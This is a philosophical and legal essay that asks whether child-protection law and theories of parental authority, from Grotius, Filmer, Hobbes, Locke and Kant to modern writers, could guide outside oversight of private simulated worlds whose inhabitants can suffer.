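# Child-protection limits on parental authority as a model for overseeing simulated inhabitants

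## Private simulated worlds and how child protection is organised

A private simulated world is a computer program, controlled by one person or company, that models an environment and the beings who live in it. Games and research models already simulate villages and economies, and nobody has shown that anything inside them feels. Philosophers also consider simulated worlds whose beings can suffer. This report calls such beings inhabitants, and whoever controls their world the world-owner. A world-owner could starve the inhabitants, rewrite their memories or switch them off without any neighbour hearing it.

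The closest familiar relation is that of a parent to a small child. The law leaves most of that relation private but overrides the parent when the child is in serious danger. Child protection is the body of law and practice for doing so. It draws on centuries of cases, which makes it an attractive model for an overseer, meaning an outside body with the power to inspect a simulated world or change how it runs. Whether the model fits depends on what justifies overriding parents and on how closely an inhabitant's position resembles a child's.

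### Why an inhabitant might matter

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake. Bostrom (2018) illustrates this in *The Interests of Digital Minds*. Kicking over a little pyramid of pebbles may wrong the person who stacked it, but it can't wrong the pebbles, which have no pains or wishes. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog even if its owner has given permission, because the owner can waive only their own complaint. Likewise, if the owner of a simulated world approves of a famine there, the famine still wrongs the inhabitants, provided they can feel hunger.

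Many philosophers of mind are functionalists, who hold that having a mind depends on how the parts of a system work together, whatever the parts are made of. On that view, a simulated inhabitant with the right organisation, in enough detail, would feel pain. Others think experience needs a living body, and no experiment has settled the question. Bostrom addresses this uncertainty with a story about two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one of them hears what might be knocking. It might also be the wind, so the other says to start fumigating. The story is a good argument for precautions that burden owners little, but a weaker one for drastic measures such as taking a world away from its owner.

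Much of the recent scepticism concerns existing AI systems. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, and that a claim to human-like rights would in any case require a unified, strongly felt experience that belongs to one subject and lasts over time. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) are more sympathetic to AI rights, but they judge that today's language models do not meet what they take to be the usual criteria for being a natural person, sentience and the capacity for self-governance. A simulated inhabitant who remembers last year's hunger and plans to avoid more would come much closer to either standard than a chatbot does. We can assume, for the sake of argument, that inhabitants can suffer.

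### The legal position at the end of 2026

No known legal system protects simulated beings as persons. According to the dominant theory described in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties, and corporations, ships and municipalities already qualify. Lawmakers could therefore extend legal personhood to simulated inhabitants, but several American legislatures have moved toward ruling it out.

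In 2022, Idaho became the first state to provide by law that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood". The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is stricter, barring all governmental entities, including courts, from granting legal personhood to an artificial intelligence or recognising it in one. A Utah judge convinced that a simulated inhabitant was in agony therefore could not treat it as a person. North Dakota's 2023 law is milder because it only excludes artificial intelligence from the statutory definition of "person", which, as Liebman points out, does not forbid granting personhood as such. Tennessee adopted a similar exclusion in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, it also covers software programs and computer algorithms, so arguing that a simulated inhabitant is not an AI would not avoid the exclusion.

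More bills are being proposed, though not all become law. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. It seems to have stalled: in June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) listed a law on AI in schools among the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator announced a bill in September to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be used to avoid criminal liability.

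These statutes are poor evidence of what legislators would think about a being that can feel pain, because few legislators were considering one. Idaho's sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and robot brothels. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost traces Washington State's bill to a dispute over legal rights for a river, and reports that Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies shifting blame for accidents onto their software. His main complaint is that none of the nine state measures he surveys has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that litigates on behalf of animals, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June.

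Proposals to give AI systems more legal standing mostly concern business. Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill that would let AI agents own and run companies able to sign contracts and hold assets, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The bill had not become law by late September. This legal status would let an AI agent trade, but it would not help a simulated inhabitant who has no food.

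A being can have legal protection without being a person, however. Bostrom notes that in the United Kingdom anyone who experiments on a living vertebrate, or on an octopus or squid, needs licences for the project, each researcher and the premises. None of these animals is a legal person. Utah's statute names nonhuman animals alongside artificial intelligence, yet cruelty to animals remains a crime there. So a legislature in one of these states could probably still outlaw cruelty to inhabitants. But it could not easily let a court take an inhabitant under its care as the court would a child, with rights that someone could assert in the inhabitant's name, without first amending its own statute.

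A prohibition alone would also do little. *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, a 2026 post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, distinguishes preventing the creation of such minds from protecting those that exist and from integrating them into society through rights to vote or own property. According to the post, protection requires a way to tell which systems have minds that matter, a way to tell what their basic interests are, monitoring, and enforcement. The first two are easy with children, because everyone knows that a child feels and roughly what a child needs. Child-protection agencies put nearly all their effort into monitoring and enforcement.

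### Child, parent and state

Child protection involves the child, the parents and the state. The child has interests but cannot secure them alone. The parents hold day-to-day authority, and their freedom to use it without interference is called parental autonomy. The state is usually in the background, but it is involved from birth because the law gives parents their powers and decides who a newborn's parents are, typically by presuming that the woman who gives birth is the mother and that her husband is the father.

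In the United States, whose system is a convenient model, a case starts with a report. Anyone may make one, and state laws require certain people, such as teachers and doctors, to do so when they have reasonable cause to suspect abuse or neglect. Agency staff then screen the report by checking whether the alleged facts, if true, would meet the legal definition of maltreatment, and whether they have enough information to find the child. Many reports go no further. A caseworker investigates the rest, normally by visiting the home and talking to the child, the parents and people who know them.

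If the investigation confirms the report, the mildest response is to keep the family together and provide services such as a safety plan, help with treatment or housing, and regular visits. If a child is in immediate danger, officials can carry out an emergency removal and justify it to a judge soon afterwards. A longer separation needs a court order, which may place the child with relatives or in foster care while the parents try to fix the problems. The last step is to end parental rights, which permanently dissolves the legal relationship and frees the child for adoption. Under a 1997 federal law, states must make reasonable efforts to keep or reunite families, but must generally move to end parental rights once a child has spent 15 of the previous 22 months in foster care.

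The steps become more intrusive and harder to undo, and the most serious ones require stronger proof. Their order can vary, since an emergency removal can come on the first day. Most cases end well before the last step.

### Parens patriae and the police power

The traditional justification for child protection by the state in English-speaking countries is *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country". Dwyer (2025), in *Clarifying Parens Patriae*, defines it as the government's inherent authority and duty to exercise protective care and control over people who cannot guard or promote their own welfare. Children are the largest such group, which also includes adults with advanced dementia or severe intellectual disability.

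The doctrine's early history is less benevolent than its name suggests. From at least the thirteenth century, English monarchs took wardship of people who could not manage their affairs, but mainly or only those who owned property, in order to extract rents. Later, the Court of Wards and Liveries looked after the Crown's interest in feudal land when the heir was a child or mentally incapable. The Supreme Court of Canada has called the origins of the protective power "lost in the mists of antiquity". Dwyer thinks it most likely began in the seventeenth century, when this jurisdiction passed to the Court of Chancery, whose judges were generally charged with doing justice and had more discretion than the common-law courts.

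Chancery at first mostly appointed guardians and preserved wards' property. Over time its judges began to intervene against abuse and neglect by parents as well as guardians, and in 1847 Lord Cottenham stated that the court's protection was not confined to children with property. Neglect at first meant failing to provide the necessities of survival, but it came to include failing to provide schooling and preventive health care. American courts adopted the power with little discussion. In a Pennsylvania case of 1839, the judges cited no authority and asked whether the "common guardian of the community" might not supersede parents who were unequal to or unworthy of the task of educating a child.

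Most of this protection now rests on statute. Britain's Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires that decisions for adults who lack capacity serve their best interests, and state codes govern child protection in America. Child-protection agencies have a separate origin. In the late nineteenth century, reformers founded private societies modelled on existing animal-protection societies, and public bodies took over the work from the 1930s. In 2014 India's Supreme Court held that courts have a duty under parens patriae to look after the rights of animals. That ruling is the nearest thing to a precedent for using the power on behalf of beings who are not human. In the doctrine's feudal beginnings, the Crown made money from its wards, and an overseer who could keep or sell a confiscated world would face the same temptation.

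The state acts as parens patriae when it makes a decision for a child or incapable adult that a competent adult would be entitled to make alone, such as whether to have an operation or whom to live with. This differs from the police power, the state's general power to regulate conduct for the good of society as a whole. Dwyer's examples of the police power include building highways and prohibiting theft, which affect children and incapable adults exactly as they affect everyone else. Courts and scholars disagree over whether the state may weigh anyone else's interests when it acts as parens patriae, and in 1967 the United States Supreme Court called the doctrine's meaning "murky".

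### The example world

Suppose someone buys a running simulated world from its maker. The world's 400 inhabitants remember their past, make plans and feel pain. Whenever life there grows dull, the owner causes a famine to create drama. A technician who maintained the system quits and reports the famines to the authorities.

Today the report would probably fail at screening, because no agency is responsible for receiving it. If an overseer did exist, it could act under something like the police power, on the ground that a trade in staged suffering is bad for the society that permits it. The inhabitants' hunger would then be one public concern among several. The overseer could instead act as parens patriae, for the sake of the 400 inhabitants themselves. The steps in a child-protection case have rough counterparts here. Investigators could examine the world's records, the owner could be ordered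 to restore the harvests, and in an emergency someone could pause the program. Removal would mean taking the inhabitants out of the owner's control, perhaps by transferring the whole running world to someone else.

The owner will base their claim to authority on having bought the world, and ultimately on the maker's work in creating it. That claim depends on whether making a being gives anyone a right to rule it and, if so, whether that right can be sold. Parents usually get the benefit of the doubt for reasons connected with raising a child. The owner may ask for the same treatment, but it is unclear which of those reasons apply to a buyer who wants entertainment.

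The inhabitants have the plainest claim, which is that they are starving and somebody could stop it. They may not know there is anyone outside to complain to. It is harder to say what kind of claimant they are. A child needs a guardian because they cannot yet judge well, but these 400 may judge well and lack only the power to use their world's controls. They might therefore want someone to free them more than someone to act as a parent.

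The technician gives one account of events that happened in private, and may bear a grudge against a former employer. How much should an outsider need to know before investigating, and how much more before taking control? If the report proves true, the overseer must decide whether it is required or only permitted to intervene, and whether it can do any better than the owner. There is no equivalent of a foster home for 400 people whose entire country runs on one machine, and whoever takes charge of that machine will have the same power over them that the owner had.

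## The view that making a being gives a right to rule it

The owner of the example world bought it, so the owner's authority over its 400 inhabitants can be no greater than what the maker could sell. The maker's claim has a long history. Several seventeenth-century writers held that parents rule their children because they brought them into existence, and the royalist Sir Robert Filmer used the idea to defend absolute monarchy. The claim combines practical authority, which is the standing to put someone under an obligation simply by telling them to do something, with ownership, which would let the maker use, alter, sell or destroy the being. A person can have one without the other. An army officer has authority over soldiers without owning them, and a farmer owns cows that have no obligations to anyone.

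### Begetting and the gift of life

In *On the original acquisition of rights over persons*, a chapter of *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius traced rights over other people mainly to generation (begetting a child), consent and crime. He held that generation gives both parents a right over the child, but that the father prevails if they disagree, because he thought men superior. He also held that this right shrinks as children mature. While children lack judgement, their parents control everything they do. Once they can judge for themselves, those still living at home must obey only in matters affecting the household, and those who have left owe their parents respect but not obedience.

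Begetting fits poorly in that list because a baby, unlike someone who consents or commits a crime, has done nothing to give another person a right over it. Begetting also cannot explain why the right should shrink, since a parent will always have begotten the child. Franklin-Hall (2012), in *Creation and Authority*, suggests that Grotius may have made a more modest claim, that the child's dependence explains why it must obey someone and begetting explains only why that someone is the parent and not a neighbour. A maker's right of this kind would determine who governs inhabitants who need governing, but would give nobody power over inhabitants who can run their own affairs.

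Filmer argued in *Patriarcha*, written around 1640 and published in 1680, that Adam ruled his descendants by right of fatherhood and that kings exercise the same power. He claimed that a father governs by his own will and that no nation gives children a legal remedy against their father's injustice. In his view, the law of nature still binds every father to do his best to preserve his family, but his children cannot enforce that duty. By this reasoning, the owner of a simulated world who staged famines would be doing wrong, but the inhabitants would have no right to make him stop.

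According to Franklin-Hall, however, Filmer accepted that the fathers of his own day had only limited rights, and said this was because the sovereign had limited them. An overseer with the state's authority could make the same argument to a private world-owner. So even the most extreme version of the maker's right, at least as Filmer held it, is no defence against government inspection.

Neither Grotius nor Filmer explains why begetting should have this effect. The best explanation is that life is a gift. A maker can tell inhabitants that they cannot complain about the terms of their lives, because without the maker they would have had no life at all. The non-identity problem lends this some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) illustrates the problem with Marie, who is taking a drug that will give any child she conceives now a withered arm.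 If she waited three months, she would have a different, healthy child, but she conceives Amy now. Many people think Marie does something wrong, even though Amy's life is worth living and the only alternative for Amy was never to exist. The maker of a harsh world can likewise point out that a gentler world would have had different inhabitants.

At most, the argument covers hardships without which the inhabitant could not have existed. Franklin-Hall allows that it might have some force for a congenital disease that shortens life, but he sees that as very different from a power of life and death over someone who already exists. In the example world, the 400 inhabitants already exist when the owner orders a famine, and without it they would have an ordinary harvest.

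The argument also permits too much. Desyllas (2025), in *What Is The Libertarian Theory of Parental Obligations?*, imagines a pilot who takes up a passenger who cannot fly, hands over a million dollars in cash and parachutes out. The money does not cancel what the pilot owes. If it did, life would be so large a gift that parents could do anything to their children, including kill them. Some philosophers also doubt that giving life is morally innocent. Seana Shiffrin, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, thinks it much easier to justify harming someone without their consent to save them from something worse than to give them a pure benefit. Her principle may condemn all procreation, which is a serious objection to it, but one can reject the full principle and still doubt that people owe obedience for a gift they did not request.

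Anyone can feed a child once it is born, but a simulated inhabitant survives only as long as somebody keeps the machine running. The maker may therefore describe life as a continuing gift, and switching the world off as ceasing to give it. That argument might affect whether an owner must run a world for ever, but it does not excuse the famines, which the owner causes by interfering with a world that is already running.

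### Hobbes on submission

Thomas Hobbes also gave parents enormous power, but he denied that it came from begetting. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that begetting would give a child two equal masters, its parents, and nobody can obey two masters. He derives dominion instead from the child's consent, whether expressed or shown in some other way. Where there are no laws of marriage, a newborn is first in its mother's power. If she feeds it, it owes her its life and must obey her, but if she abandons it and a stranger takes it in, dominion passes to the stranger. Hobbes supposes that everyone promises obedience to whoever can save or destroy them.

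Infants cannot promise anything. Franklin-Hall offers a charitable reading, on which small children obey from habit, like trained animals, and not because they are obligated to. Their obedience becomes tacit consent as they come to understand what an obligation is.

A world-owner might prefer Hobbes's account to Filmer's, because Hobbes bases authority over a being on the power to save or destroy it, regardless of who made it. Whoever runs the machine has that power over the inhabitants. But if an overseer seized the machine, the owner would lose that power to the overseer, and with it the claim to rule.

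Hobbes also requires more than power. He thinks a captive in chains has no obligations and may justly escape or even kill his captor. Obligation begins only when the captive promises obedience in exchange for life and bodily liberty. The 400 have never heard of their owner and have promised him nothing, so they look more like the captive in chains. Had they submitted, Hobbes would deny that the famines wronged them, since he holds that a servant authorises whatever the master does. That conclusion depends on his view that fear does not invalidate a promise, which modern courts reject for promises made at gunpoint.

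### Locke's reply to Filmer

John Locke sets out to refute Filmer at length in *Two Treatises of Government* (1690), and he takes up the argument from begetting in the sixth chapter of the First Treatise. He complains that Filmer never says why begetting a child should give absolute power over it, so he supplies the best reason he has heard from others, that fathers give their children life. He answers this argument in several steps in sections 52 to 54.

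He first observes that someone who gives a thing does not always have a right to take it back. This is plausible, but it leaves open that the giver sometimes has that right.

Locke next denies that fathers give life at all. Philosophers do not know what life consists in, anatomists admit after careers of dissection that they cannot explain many parts of the body, and a ploughman who fathers a child knows even less. To give life, Locke says in section 53, would be to fashion the parts of a living creature, fit them to their uses and put a living soul into them, which only God could do. Anyone with that power might have "some pretence to destroy his own workmanship" ("pretence" here means a claim). Locke challenges any father who thinks he qualifies to list the parts of his child's body and their uses, say when sensation began, and mend the child when it is out of order.

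Locke adds in section 54 that making something so intricate would require an intention to make it. He thinks most fathers intend only to satisfy an appetite. He says even couples who want a child are only the occasion of its existence, and compares them to Deucalion and his wife, who in Greek myth repopulated the earth by throwing stones over their shoulders.

Locke also argues that even if making a child did bring absolute power, the mother would have at least an equal share, since the child grows in her body and out of her substance. Filmer needed a single ruler, but begetting a child would give power to both parents. Likewise, if a team of 200 engineers built a simulated world, making it would not give any one of them sole power over its inhabitants.

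### Nozick and Okin on owning children

Locke's theory of property seems to undermine his own reply. He held that people who work on unowned materials come to own the result, as a farmer owns a crop. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick observed that people would then seem to own whatever they make, including their children. Nozick took the passage about anatomists as Locke's attempt to avoid this conclusion by requiring that makers understand the whole process of making. But someone who plants and waters a seed does not understand how it becomes a tree, and Locke certainly thinks that person owns the tree.

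Nozick also ruled out two other replies Locke might give. Locke cannot say that human beings are the kind of thing nobody can own, because he says that God owns them. Nor can he say that God's ownership of human beings prevents us from owning them, because God made everything else too, and by the same reasoning nobody could own a field.

In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), Susan Moller Okin argued that Nozick's theory of acquisition leads to the absurd conclusion that mothers own their children. The theory starts from the premise that people own themselves, and therefore own their labour and what they produce with it. Okin pointed out that people are also products of labour. A woman who has freely received or bought sperm makes a baby with nothing but her own body and its nourishment, so on Nozick's principles she should own the baby. But if mothers own everyone, nobody owns themselves,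 which contradicts the theory's starting premise. Okin took this as a reason to reject the theory.

Andersson (2007), in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory*, replies that the result is repugnant but not contradictory. Because Nozick ties rights to the capacity to shape one's life by an overall plan, he could accept that parents own small children, who become self-owners as they acquire that capacity. She also strengthens Okin's argument by adding that fathers usually contribute to the making too, and that parental ownership might last for the child's whole life, in which case nobody would own themselves. She herself proposes that children own themselves from the start because they have the potential to become moral subjects.

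Desyllas finds a different fault in the idea that children begin as property and later become self-owners. In libertarian theory, people acquire things by using a body and labour they already own. Someone who starts out as property owns neither, and so cannot acquire themselves. If the 400 inhabitants were property when their maker first ran the program, they would seem much more like slaves than children, because only their owner could free them, however wise or capable they became.

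### Creating and producing

Franklin-Hall thinks Nozick misread the passage about anatomists. He reads Locke as accepting that parents make children in the way farmers make crops, and as denying only that parents create them as God does. Locke broadly shares Thomas Aquinas's conception of creation, in which to create a thing is to bring it into being from nothing and fix its nature and proper ends, while to produce a thing is to rearrange what already exists. A producer has whatever rights the moral law allows, whereas a creator's will determines what that law is.

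This solves the problem of the tree for Locke. The farmer did not create the nature of plants any more than the father created human nature, so neither has a creator's unlimited power. The farmer can still own the tree, because Locke believes that God gave humanity the use of plants and animals, within limits. Parents cannot own their children, because Locke's rules of property exist to let equals share the earth without taking advantage of one another, and so do not allow anyone to own one of those equals.

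This reading of Locke is persuasive and makes his position much more coherent than Nozick allowed. But it leaves the creator's absolute right intact and denies only that human parents have it.

### A maker who designs the inhabitants

Franklin-Hall notices the difficulty in a footnote, asking whether people would have a creator's rights over a rational being if bioengineering or artificial intelligence enabled them to design its nature. Locke may have been too pessimistic in assuming that nobody would ever understand enough to do this. Perhaps he could answer that people are God's workmanship, so anything they make also belongs to God. But Franklin-Hall admits that this answer would make the argument about parents' ignorance hardly necessary.

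Someone who wrote the inhabitants' minds component by component could meet every one of Locke's challenges. This builder could list the parts and their functions, find in the records when sensation began, and repair an inhabitant who malfunctioned, and would also have intended to make them. But a builder who let simple programs evolve for a million generations, or who copied a scan of a living person's brain, might understand the inhabitants' thoughts no better than the ploughman understood his son's.

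Aquinas would not call making simulated inhabitants creation, since the builder only rearranges electrical charges in a machine that already exists. Locke has weaker grounds for refusing the word, because he thought a thing's nature consists in the arrangement of its parts. A builder who arranges all the parts can therefore fairly claim to have fixed its nature. So Locke's argument from ignorance fails against the most skilled builders, who also have the most complete control.

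It is harder for a builder to determine the inhabitants' proper purpose than their anatomy. The builder could certainly make them long to please their owner. For Locke, a creature's faculties and desires show its proper purpose because a wise God chose them. Without God in the argument, the inhabitants' longing to please shows only what the builder wanted, and implanting a wish for servitude seems to be something else the builder must justify. Philosophers of religion dispute whether even God's authority comes from having made us.

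### Two possible repairs

Locke also argues from equality. He says that beings with similar rational faculties were not made for one another's use. To qualify, they need only be able to form general ideas and understand a law that applies to them, which he thinks almost every adult can do. They do not need human bodies. He says that a monkey with enough reason to draw conclusions about general ideas would be subject to law and would in that sense count as a man. By the same standard, the 400 inhabitants, who remember and plan, are their maker's equals, however much the maker knows about their construction.

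Locke's argument is weakest on why reason should make beings equal. He says God placed all rational creatures in the world as servants of one master, but the builder of a simulated world might reply that its inhabitants have a different master. A secular version would need the premise that the ability to govern one's own life is itself a reason against domination by others, wherever that ability came from. Many people now believe this about human beings, and they would need a further reason to exclude beings whose designer is known.

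Immanuel Kant offers a more radical reply in the *Science of Right*, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He argues (6:280–281 in the standard numbering) that a child is a person and that we cannot conceive of a physical process producing a free being. We should therefore think of begetting as bringing a person into the world without that person's consent. Kant concludes that parents owe it to the child to make it content with its condition, as far as they can. They may not destroy it as if they had manufactured it or owned it, or abandon it to chance.

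Locke concedes that a sufficiently skilled maker might have a claim over the being. Kant holds that no amount of skill could give the maker such a claim, because nobody can manufacture freedom, and that the act of making instead gives the maker obligations to the being. His point concerns how we must regard someone who acts for reasons when we decide how to treat them. Embryologists can describe many of the steps that produce a child, and we don't conclude that the child is an artefact. A critic could object that a simulated inhabitant is plainly the product of a physical process, and that the builder can point to every step. But if Kant's point holds for children despite embryology, it is hard to see why a builder's design documents should defeat it.

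Both repairs protect only rational or free beings, and a maker could choose to make beings that are neither. Locke counts infants as equals because they will grow into reason, but a maker could design inhabitants who feel hunger and never develop. Locke would class them with the lower animals, which people may own and use. He still thinks owners may not destroy living things without some nobler purpose, and relieving boredom is unlikely to qualify. Bostrom's example of the kicked dog is a better guide than Locke or Kant, because even if the maker owned the inhabitants, their capacity to suffer would count against the famines.

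### What inhabitants might owe their maker

Perhaps making a being entitles the maker to something less than a right to rule it, such as service or gratitude. Stanisław Lem explored this in "Non Serviam" (1971), a story written as a review of an imaginary scientific book. Its hero, Professor Dobb, creates worlds in a computer and fills them with thinking beings called personoids, who know nothing of the world outside. Dobb listens, without speaking to them, as they argue about whether they have a creator and what they would owe one.

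In "Non Serviam", whose title is Latin for "I will not serve", a personoid named Adan argues that a creator who has left his existence in doubt cannot justly punish those who fail to believe in him or serve him. Adan thinks the personoids should work out how to treat one another without reference to a creator. Dobb, who created them, agrees. He could add an afterlife to the machine, reward the believers and torment the rest, but he thinks this would be a contemptible use of total power over innocents. He does not believe that making them entitles him to their love, gratitude or service. He also knows that the university will one day tell him to switch the machine off, and he means to delay this for as long as he can.

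Adan's argument relies on the creator's silence, so a world-owner could avoid it by announcing himself. The owner would still need to show why the inhabitants should serve him. Locke thinks children owe their parents honour for begetting them, and that no magistrate can release them from this duty, but he insists that honour does not include absolute obedience. The maker of the example world might deserve something similar if the world was good before the sale, but someone who starves its people for amusement has a much weaker case.

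### The bought world

Even if the maker did have a right to rule the inhabitants, the buyer would have it only if it could be transferred. Filmer believed that a father could transfer his power over his children to anyone, while Grotius believed that paternal authority is so personal that nobody can take it from the father and give it to another.

Locke shows why a right based on begetting has to be personal. In section 74 of *Two Treatises of Government*, he supposes for the sake of argument that Adam both owned the earth and ruled his children because he had begotten them. When Adam dies, his eldest son can inherit the land but not the fatherhood, because he did not beget his brothers. If begetting is the only basis for the right, only someone who has begotten can hold it. Someone who buys the example world from its maker is in the same position as the eldest son, because the buyer did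 not make it.

Adoption transfers parental authority, but a court approves the transfer for the child's sake, and the law forbids parents to sell their children. Locke held that parental authority comes with the work of raising a child, so a foster father who does that work has as much authority as a natural father. Someone who buys a simulation for entertainment has not taken on that work for its inhabitants.

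Hobbes helps the buyer more, since he lets parents decide by contract which of them has dominion over a child. But he bases dominion on the child's submission to whoever keeps it alive, and the buyer is starving people who have never submitted to him.

That leaves ownership, which people can sell. A buyer who claims authority over the 400 by purchase must argue that they were the maker's property, like the machine they run on. If Locke is right about rational equals or Kant is right about persons, the 400 were never property, and the maker had no right to sell them. The buyer may have valid title to the hardware and the software copyright, but neither includes ownership of the people.

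When a company develops a simulated world, its employees design the inhabitants, and the employees' contracts give the company the rights to their work. The company did not make the inhabitants itself. If its claim to rule them comes from the engineers, that claim has the same flaw as the claim of someone who buys a world, and has it from the first day the program runs. The engineers' own claim, if they have one, would be a share in Locke's joint dominion, and they would keep it after leaving for other jobs.

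## The view that authority comes from the duty to care and ends with maturity

Locke raised joint dominion only to embarrass Filmer. In his own theory, parents have power over a child only while they are raising it, so engineers who left for other jobs would keep no authority over the inhabitants. This theory might suit a world-owner better than a right based on begetting, since someone can look after inhabitants without having made them. But a power that comes from looking after people can be used only for that purpose, and it ends when they can look after themselves.

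### Locke on raising children

In *Of Paternal Power*, the sixth chapter of the Second Treatise, Locke has to reconcile the obedience of children with his belief that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's will. He says that children are not born with this equality but are meant to grow into it. He compares their subjection to swaddling clothes, which support a baby, loosen as it grows and finally drop off.

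Locke argues from a definition of freedom, in which a free person follows their own will within the limits of a law. The basic law is the one that reason discovers. No law binds people who cannot know it, and a newborn cannot know this one. Someone else must therefore understand the law for the child, and that person must also decide for the child. Locke holds that parents have a duty to do this, and in section 58 he derives their power from that duty. Once the child can understand the law, the parents have fulfilled their duty and their power ends. The standard is modest, and English law presumed that people met it at 21, or in some cases sooner. After that, Locke considers father and son equally free.

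Until their children mature, parents may use whatever discipline will make them healthy, capable and useful to themselves and others. They may make the children work for their keep if the family's circumstances require it. They may not kill their children or take what the children have earned or received from others. People remain under someone's government for as long as they lack enough reason to know the law, which may be all their lives.

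In Locke's account, God made Adam an adult, able from the first moment to support himself and govern his actions by reason, so he never needed a parent. A simulated inhabitant who begins life as a competent adult is in the same position. If Locke is right, nobody has parental power over her, even on the day the program first runs.

On Franklin-Hall's reading, Locke treats parental power as an office. People may use property for their own benefit, but someone who holds an office must use its powers for those they govern, and can forfeit it by neglecting them. Franklin-Hall infers from Locke's account of revolution that forfeiture would take a long series of abuses, not just a few lapses. Everyone else would then have a duty to see that somebody met the child's needs. Locke thought God had indicated who should normally hold the office by giving mothers milk and both parents a strong affection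 for their offspring. Franklin-Hall points out that anyone who doesn't share this belief needs another way of choosing the office-holder.

Locke noticed that many fathers still control their grown children, and he explained it by inheritance. A son who hopes for the family land will do what his father wants. Locke thought this gave the father no more authority than a Frenchman has over an Englishman who hopes to inherit from him. The owner of the example world controls its weather and could get the 400 to do almost anything by promising them rain. That would be the same kind of bargaining power, and anyone who stole the password would have it too.

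### Murphy on reasons to comply

Someone might accept all this about human parents and still think that a being far enough above human adults could rule them as we rule children. God is the usual candidate, and philosophers of religion have asked whether even God can obligate adults just by commanding them. In *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), Murphy argued that created rational beings have decisive reason to submit to God's rule, but that they are under God's authority only so far as they have chosen to let God's decisions replace their own.

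Murphy's position depends on the difference between having a reason to do what someone commands and being obligated by the command itself. A bully who threatens to beat a pupil gives him a reason to hand over his lunch money, but that reason comes from the threat rather than the command. Likewise, God's power to punish disobedience would not amount to authority. Perfect knowledge and goodness would make God's commands excellent evidence of what people ought to do, but evidence that an act is right does not make it right.

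Gratitude doesn't establish authority either, though it is a more tempting basis. Murphy gives the example of a person who ought to give their baseball card collection to a friend who saved their life. The cards don't belong to the friend until the person hands them over. Likewise, people who refused to submit to God might be ungrateful, but their ingratitude would not put them under God's authority.

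These arguments apply more strongly to a world-owner, who is neither all-knowing nor perfectly good. Suppose a well-meaning owner sees a flood coming and tells the inhabitants to move uphill. They would be foolish to stay, but only because of the flood, and a neighbour who had noticed the river rising could have given them the same reason to go.

### Hadsell's argument from a duty

Hadsell (2024), in *Divine authority as divine parenthood*, accepts that power, knowledge and gratitude do not give God authority, and tries to derive it from a duty instead. His argument has five steps:

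1. Whoever causes a person to exist has a duty to enter a close relationship with that person, and disrespects them by failing to do so without good reason.
2. God causes every human being to exist, and so has this duty to every human being.
3. God is holy and human beings are not, which stands in the way of the relationship. God must therefore make them holy.
4. Making people holy means shaping their characters through their own choices, and God can do this only by giving them commands that they are obligated to follow.
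5. Nobody can have a duty to do something they are unable to do. Since God has a duty to make people holy, and cannot do it without practical authority, God has practical authority.

Hadsell supports the first step by comparing parents with a careless driver. The driver has duties to the person he injured that other people do not have, and sending someone else to the hospital in his place would be disrespectful. Parents, like the driver, are responsible for someone's being in need, though Hadsell doesn't think that having a child injures it. A baby needs almost everything, including a lasting relationship with a few adults, and its parents could not meet these needs without authority over its meals, its medical care and much else.

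The fourth step is more controversial. Some philosophers think God could simply override a person's will and make them good, as a mother changes a toddler's nappy without asking. Hadsell assumes they are wrong. He also thinks God's authority does not depend on anyone's consent. In his view, a rebel who wants nothing to do with God is like an especially disobedient child who, deep down, still longs for the relationship.

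The last step resembles an earlier claim by the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel von Pufendorf, who held that nature gives us a right to whatever is absolutely necessary for carrying out its commands. But if a supposed duty requires a power that someone lacks, we could also conclude that they don't have the duty, or have only a duty to do what they can without the power. Suppose a man promises a dying friend to stop the friend's grown daughter from drinking. Even if giving her orders were the only method that would work, she would have no obligation to obey him. Parents of small children do have authority, so something else about small children must explain it.

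### Swan on grown children

We justify parents' authority partly by young children's inability to weigh reasons and decide sensibly for themselves. Swan points out in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?* that this justification doesn't apply to adults, who can do both, however badly by God's standards. He agrees that God is our parent, that people need a relationship with God, and that someone who rebels against God is making a terrible mistake. But adults often make mistakes, and we don't conclude that whoever knows better can put them under an obligation.

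Hadsell had anticipated a similar objection, which he found in Locke. He replies that a parent's task may last as long as the child lives. He cites the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, who argues that parents expose a child to risks by having it, that some of these risks last for life, and that parents must keep trying to reduce them, though how they do so changes as the child grows up. God's task also lasts a lifetime, because on most Christian views nobody becomes perfectly holy before death. Hadsell concludes that since the authority exists for the sake of the task, it lasts until the task is complete.

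Swan replies that a lasting responsibility is different from a lasting right to rule. A mother who sees her adult son heading for a disastrous investment may warn him or plead with him, but she can no longer oblige him to be home by nine. He may go on deferring to her, but if he respectfully stops, she has no grounds for complaint. Teachers, friends and pastors also have continuing roles in forming an adult's character, but these don't entitle them to give binding orders.

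This reply is convincing, because a duty binds the parent while a right to rule binds someone else, and the duty can continue for decades after the right has ended. Hadsell also points out that some teenagers are as mature as many 18-year-olds and still have to obey their parents. But that may show only that the law needs a fixed age, which will be wrong for some people on either side of it.

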